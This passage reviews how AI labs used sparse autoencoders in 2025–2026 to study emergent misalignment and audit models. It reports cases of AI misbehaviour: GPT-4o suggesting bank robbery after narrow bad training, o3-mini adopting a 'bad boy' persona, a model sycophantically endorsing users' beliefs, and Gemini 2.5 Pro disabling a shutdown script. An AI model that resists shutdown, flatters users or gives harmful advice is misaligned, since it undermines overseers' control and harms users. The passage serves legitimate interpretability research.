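In this period, OpenAI mainly used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. The resulting model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

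The team looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on ordinary text. They ran the original and the retrained models on the same 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. Then they steered GPT-4o with each latent and kept the ten that made it misbehave most. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, was active in every misaligned model they examined.

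The team chose the ten latents because they made GPT-4o misbehave, so that effect is unsurprising. Steering in the opposite direction suppressed bad behaviour in the retrained models, which is more impressive. The team could also use the toxic persona latent to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before their ordinary tests found anything wrong.

Some support for the persona explanation came from outside the SAE. Wang and colleagues rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and in the reasoning it wrote before replying, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by other groups in which separately trained misaligned models ended up with nearly the same direction in their activations, and in which different narrow tasks changed overlapping parts of the weights.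 Together these findings make it likely that the models share some internal cause of misbehaviour, but they don't show that OpenAI's SAE isolated that cause exactly. The same paper notes that studies of activations have found persona and writing style entangled.

Two follow-ups extended the method. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* concerns the latents whose activity fell most after the bad training, several of which were related to helpful assistants. In December 2025 Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to find the responsible latents without needing a second model for comparison. For a latent with direction *d*, they calculated

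δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation, and *g* measures how the loss on a particular answer changes as the activation changes. Suppose that moving one unit along *d* lowers the loss by 0.5, and that the activation lies two units further along *d* than usual. Then δ is 1, meaning that the answer would become less likely, with a loss about 1 higher, if the latent's direction were at its average. A latent with a much higher δ for bad answers than for good answers to the same prompts is a suspect.

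Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model with emergent misalignment and on one that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. They called the latent "provocative" because it activated on heated political writing and produced incendiary replies.

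They compared their latents with latents chosen by the older method and with random ones, but not with directions found by a simpler method. The formula uses only a latent's direction, so they could have scored a plain difference between average activations in the same way. The experiments therefore show that an SAE can find an effective direction, but not that finding one requires an SAE. The provocative latent is also broad, and may capture a tone of voice common to both kinds of bad answer.

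OpenAI has also worked on building models that are easier to understand from the start. In late 2025, Leo Gao and others there trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to few others. This approach needs no SAE and is close to the first remedy that *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed.

### DeepMind's pragmatism and its second collection

At the end of November 2025, DeepMind's team explained its change of direction more fully in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering a network and recommended starting from a task with a measurable result, then trying the simplest methods first. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once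 the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied, so the researchers didn't need to look at its activations.

The team criticizes its own SAE research, saying it learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because it measured reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what a better score would mean. Like Peng and colleagues, it still values SAEs for discovery, but not for studying something researchers can already name.

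The team pivoted partly because of poor results, but it also cites the speed of AI progress, the new problems that reasoning models present, and its own comparative advantage. One commenter objected that researchers rarely know in advance which work will lead to a breakthrough, and the team concedes that its members disagree about how much open-ended research to keep. A lab that expected slower AI progress might have carried on despite the same results.

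Gemma Scope 2 suggests that DeepMind did not abandon SAEs. The release covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders and tools that span several layers. At least four of the technical paper's six authors also co-wrote the March 2025 post. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team has lowered the priority of fundamental research on such tools.

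The new collection addresses two known faults. Every SAE for a base model now has a version adapted to the chat model, and DeepMind used Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. But DeepMind explains the release as a response to a surge of work that uses SAEs. That surge is evidence of demand for SAEs and doesn't show that they are accurate. Some of the demand exists because DeepMind had already given outsiders hundreds of free SAEs.

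### Where the labs stand

The newest statements come from different dates, and OpenAI's position is the least explicit.

| Lab | Use of SAEs since 2025 | View of SAEs | Other methods it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Examining models before release, up to 2026 | Informative, but incomplete and hard to interpret; little help in the NLA auditing test | NLAs, attribution graphs, activation oracles |
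| OpenAI | Tracing bad behaviour to latents, up to December 2025 | A possible early warning of misalignment | Reading models' reasoning; sparse models |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2 | Good for discovery, but not worth what the field had invested | The simplest method that works on the task |

In the second half of 2026, most of the public argument was about neurons. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who thought the day Cammarata's essay appeared might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. Ball was giving his own opinion, and Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, was less enthusiastic. Similarly, the work on neurons by Anthropic's fellows does not mean that Anthropic has finished with SAEs.

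Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers as having abandoned the hope of "One True Technique". The labs' record fits that loss of hope better than it fits a dispute over facts, because none of them has withdrawn its 2024 observations. Anthropic's auditing results and DeepMind's probing results both show that an SAE can have readable latents and still fail to help with the task.

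The labs first diverged over how useful SAEs were, when DeepMind compared them with simpler alternatives and decided that the gains didn't justify the effort. They then diverged further because their priorities differed. Anthropic needs to examine particular models before releasing them, so a tool that occasionally suggests a good hypothesis is worth having, provided that someone checks the hypothesis another way. DeepMind's team was deciding where to spend years of research, and SAEs would have had to be more useful to justify that commitment.

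The labs' current views are no more independent than their earlier ones. DeepMind's list of uses for SAEs includes Anthropic's work on finding a model's hidden goal, and its main example of simple steering is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey and Marks of Anthropic gave feedback on a draft of DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the study in which SAE probes failed to help on 113 tasks, later co-led Anthropic's NLA paper. Dan Mossing, who worked on OpenAI's persona research, co-wrote that paper.
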